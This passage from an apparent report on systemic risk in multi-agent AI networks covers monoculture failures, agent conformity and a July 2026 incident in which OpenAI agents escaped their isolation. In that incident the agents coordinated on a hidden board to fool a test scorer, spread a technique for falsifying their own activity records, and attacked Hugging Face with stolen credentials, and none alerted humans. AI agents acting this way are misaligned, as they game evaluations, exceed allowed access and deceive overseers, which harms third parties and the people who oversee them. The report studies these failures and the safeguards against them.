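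A few accounts on Moltbook got nearly all the attention, but it is unclear whether they could spread a convention or an error. Only about 1% of links between commenters and authors ran both ways, whereas in the naming game both agents learn from every interaction. The median account was active for less than two and a half minutes, which leaves little time for repeated contact. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes early activity as closer to parallel reaction than to sustained conversation.

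Price and colleagues also drew a network that linked any two agents that had posted in the same forum. It had about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or more than 60% of all possible pairs, because so many had posted in the general forum. Such links are weak evidence of who influenced whom.

The site's interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so the data leave out some connections for the most popular authors, and nobody could verify that every account belonged to an AI agent. Moltbook shows that attention among agents can become very concentrated within days, but the data don't show whether agents that get the attention can change what the others do.

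### Copies of one model

Agents can also fail together without influencing one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments in which copies of its Claude models made the same choice. When 30 agents began building a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. In another test, agents were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program and then ran into similar failures.

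Agents that settle on the same name for something do no harm, but problems arise when they all make the same demands on a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. This resembles the 2010 flash crash more than a chain of bank failures, because each agent was reacting to the same situation.

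Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in ordinary use, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. The agents in these experiments had nearly identical starting points, so the results are probably close to the worst case.

Groups of agents can also hold on to a shared mistake even when individual members have evidence against it. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent each showed that the other was better. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the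 majority opinion* that two other preprints also suggest that models conform to incorrect answers.

The shared model is not the only explanation for this failure. The experiment gave every agent the same misleading facts, and groups of people often fail similar tests. A mixture of models might fail too.

In another experiment, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. Making agents more sceptical would help them reject a liar, but Anthropic points out that it could also lead a group to dismiss the one member that is right.

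None of these experiments compared copies of one model with a mix of models from different developers. The closest measurement is in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, where forecasting agents using different models shared fewer errors than copies of one model did, but still shared many. The overlap could be lower for work such as coding, where an agent can test its answer.

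## The July 2026 OpenAI agents incident and the proposed safeguards

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave access to the records to three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI. Their account is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

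### How the behaviour spread

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the internal store they all installed software from. Late on 8 July, one agent used the store to post a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

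By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this board. They asked questions, shared code and gave each other assignments. They spent much of their effort trying to fool the program that scored the test, because they believed it would check how each agent had reached its answer. They had got this idea from the paper describing the test, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check.

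Some agents were trying to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. On 10 July one of them posted working login details for the site, and early the next morning it found a way to reach private data there. After another agent confirmed the method on the board, the share of board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

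Few agents objected. The investigators describe one that judged the activity malicious and stayed out, and another that carried on but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

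### Contagion or a common cause

The agents may have changed one another's behaviour (contagion), or they may have behaved alike because they were nearly identical and had similar tasks. Cutting the links between agents would stop only contagion. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model.

The board looks like the product of a common cause. OpenAI had switched to a fresh copy of the software store on 6 July, which erased the messages on an earlier board. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents had created a new board. The agent that started the main board about five hours later didn't know about that one. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

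The later history of the mailboxes looks more like contagion. One agent inspected another's mailbox and noted in its reasoning that it would adopt the new convention. A technique for falsifying parts of an agent's own activity record spread in a similar way. At least three agents seem to have discovered a version early on, but it spread only after another agent posted ready-made code with instructions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain successful uses of the technique. The investigators reconstructed the times of these events, so the order of the earliest ones is uncertain.

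The attack probably involved both. Agents launched on different days turned to Hugging Face at about the same time, soon after the posts about it. That timing is hard to explain by each agent's own progress on its task. One agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But agents could also have read the same news and drawn the same conclusion, much as traders did in the 2010 flash crash. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't check these labels closely.

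A cleaner test would give identical agents the same tasks and let a randomly chosen half read the board. If 90% of the connected agents and 2% of the isolated ones attacked Hugging Face, access to the board would explain nearly all of the connected agents' attacks. Equal rates would suggest that access had no effect. To separate persuasion from a shared reaction to news, the experimenters could also show some agents only the technical findings and others the same findings plus evidence that their peers were joining the attack.

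Wijk and colleagues had no such comparison group, because OpenAI had selected transcripts that showed use of the board or signs of the intrusion. They could establish which agents read and wrote many of the messages, and sometimes that one agent had copied another, but not how many agents would have attacked without the board. Most plausibly, similar agents were already inclined to cheat and look for help, and the board then directed hundreds of them at one target. Their similarity may also have made contagion easier. Agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, and the investigators suggest the reason was that the agents were the same or similar models doing similar work.

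*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) proposes an epidemic model of such incidents. In the model, a rare "mutation" makes one agent misbehave, contagion spreads the behaviour to other agents, and an agent recovers when it corrects itself. To test how readily agents continue misbehaviour they would seldom start, the researchers built 20 scenarios and ran them on four model set-ups. On normal tasks, agents took harmful actions in 0% to 5% of cases. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already under way and told the agent to continue, the rate was 40% to 95%, which was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they requested the same harmful action directly.

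These figures probably overstate the effect of an ordinary message, since the agent received the unsafe work as its own unfinished task rather than as a stranger's suggestion. The experiment also stopped at one recipient, so it measured susceptibility rather than spread through a network. It still suggests that making misbehaviour rarer may not be enough, because a single agent can set off wider harm if the others readily join in. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting something harmful, two will do so on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 86%.

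### Watching the network and recording its links

Hammond and colleagues recommend monitoring networks of agents, simulating them and making them more stable. Monitoring the whole network can reveal patterns in the traffic between agents that no single transcript would show. OpenAI had plenty of warning signs. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). On 4 July, agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed, and failed to act on, several warnings.

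According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The company plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more closely, which could be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to analyze about 1,300 transcripts, or some $300 each, although that included many repeated analyses. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, read most of the material, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems they do.

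In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie and colleagues tested an extra layer between agents that traces each claim back through earlier messages and tries to stop errors from spreading, without reorganising the team. It raised the defence success rate from 0.32 to over 0.89, but required extra processing as messages passed between agents. This approach suits false statements, but it might have done little against the Hugging Face attack, where the most damaging messages contained working login details and methods.

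A record of which systems depend on which would have shown that the supposedly isolated agents all used one software store. Wu and colleagues looked for similar hidden links in 14 public agent-testing setups. In one, two separate environments could exchange data over a default network, and turning off the recipient's network access blocked the transfer. But many agents need that access to do their jobs. A record of intended links would also miss improvised ones. The OpenAI agents communicated through outside services and Hugging Face datasets as well as the main board.

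Financial supervisors have started to ask for this kind of record. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. It set out indicators, including some that authorities could use to track how heavily firms depend on a few AI suppliers. These would help supervisors see that dependence but wouldn't reduce it. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned in April 2025 that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

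### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines why teams of Claude agents sometimes act less safely than one agent running the same model. In one task, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both goals, and the researchers measured which one the agents sacrificed.

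A team of one manager and eight coders running Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent. With two less capable models, the gap was only about 1 point for one and 5 points for the other. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix a problem when they found one. Differences in testing, discovering harm and attempting a fix statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. This sounds similar to the reasoning of the OpenAI agents that thought reporting wasn't their task.

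The researchers then changed how the team worked. This table gives the average improvement over the original team across five models.

| Change | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Shared group chat | 12.5, not statistically significant |
| Written safety specification | 15 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26 |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 |

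The safety lead could change any part of the program. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably help either. Combining a safety lead with a specification was the most reliable change, although in a second task, recommending news articles, it only partly closed the gap for one model.

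One tradeoff is higher spending, since a program that catches more sepsis cases generally treats more patients. A program that treated everyone would get a perfect safety score but far exceed the cost target. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were cooperative. A safety lead chosen from the agents on the OpenAI board might have joined the attack.

### Simulation, mixed models and gradual updates

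Simulation lets developers test a network before anyone depends on it, but the results may not carry over to other tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap between team and single agent in the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, in the news task. Small simulations may also miss some effects, because some conventions in the naming game became predictable only in large populations. Running thousands of agents for several days is expensive, and a cheaper simulation has to assume how agents respond to each other, which is often what the developer wants to learn.

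Using several models should make it less likely that one flaw affects every agent, but the forecasting results suggest only a modest benefit. Both models took part in the OpenAI incident, though they came from the same developer. A mixed network also costs more to maintain, and some of its agents will be weaker than the best model available.

Gradual updates limit how many agents a new flaw can reach. Suppose an update leaves agents open to an error that agents without the update ignore. If every agent had the update, each affected agent would pass the error to 3 others. With 10% of agents updated, the reproduction number is 0.3 and the average cascade reaches 1.4 agents. The average rises to 2.5 at 20% and 10 at 30%. At 40%, the reproduction number is 1.2 and cascades can keep growing. A developer who measures small cascades would see them getting larger before the reproduction number passes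 1, when one who checks only for large failures could still find nothing wrong. Slower updates also leave old flaws in place for longer, which is a serious drawback when the update is a security fix.

### Protecting hubs and halting the network

Protecting hubs should be an efficient way to limit the spread of errors, because an error planted in a team's manager spread much further than one planted in a worker. Safeguards could include stricter checks on what a hub receives and limits on what it can order other agents to do, but both slow down the agent that all the others depend on.

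It is hard to predict which agents will become hubs. One agent on the OpenAI board sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Yet other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. Guarding this early coordinator might not have prevented the attack, but securing the shared store would have removed the main channel.

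An automatic halt stops activity when some measure passes a limit, like the five-second pause in futures trading during the flash crash. The incident included something close to an accidental test of such a halt. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the board's agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended them. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply. It's impossible to tell how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators rather than from losing so many agents.

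The halt didn't remove what the agents had left behind, and a later group rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing method the earlier agents had developed. A halt therefore needs to cover shared storage too, although clearing the store on 6 July had delayed the agents by only about two days. A halt also interrupts legitimate work, and a limit on message volume low enough to catch an attack early may stop the network on any busy day.

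### Links that correct errors also carry them

The same board carried both the veto on emailing a dataset owner and the stolen login details. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyse the trade-off between improving agents' accuracy and limiting the spread of false claims. Each agent in the model forms its own answer, hears one answer from each neighbour and adopts the majority view. Having more neighbours makes the majority more accurate, but it also allows a false claim to spread to more agents.

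In their example there are 32 agents, and each answer is right 65% of the time. For the majority to be right 90% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours. If every agent has k neighbours, the reproduction number of a false claim is

R = q × τ × k

where q is the probability that an agent exposed to the claim adopts it, and τ is the average exposure each link carries while the sender is spreading the claim, here 0.12. The network is both accurate and safe only if k is at least 16 and R is below 1.

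| Chance of adopting the claim (q) | R with 16 neighbours | Most neighbours with R below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (everyone) |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 |

In the last row, no arrangement of links meets both requirements. The only solution is to change the agents or how they communicate, for example by making them check claims before passing them on.

The result depends on every link carrying a fixed amount of exposure. If each sender instead has a fixed total to divide among its recipients, adding links weakens each one, and R stays the same. A fixed amount per link seems closer to a message board, where a post takes the same effort to write however many agents read it, while a fixed total might suit a system that strictly limits how much each agent can send.

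Niu and colleagues also tested six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 tasks. The agent that started with a false claim convinced an average of 0.67 others when it had 2 neighbours, 1.33 when it had 4 and 1.67 when it had 5. About a third of the exposed agents adopted the claim in each arrangement, so the increase came from exposing more agents. When the researchers let the claim keep spreading on 12 of the tasks, it reached 20% of the other agents with 2 neighbours and 33% with 4 or 5. The test was small and didn't measure whether the extra links improved accuracy.

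The calculation also assumes that agents make independent mistakes, which overstates the benefit of dense networks. With the error correlation of 0.40 found among different forecasting models, even an unlimited number of forecasters would be only as accurate as 1/0.40 = 2.5 independent ones. At the 0.68 found for copies of one model, the limit is about 1.5. If other tasks are similar, most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first few links, while each further link still adds another way for errors to spread.
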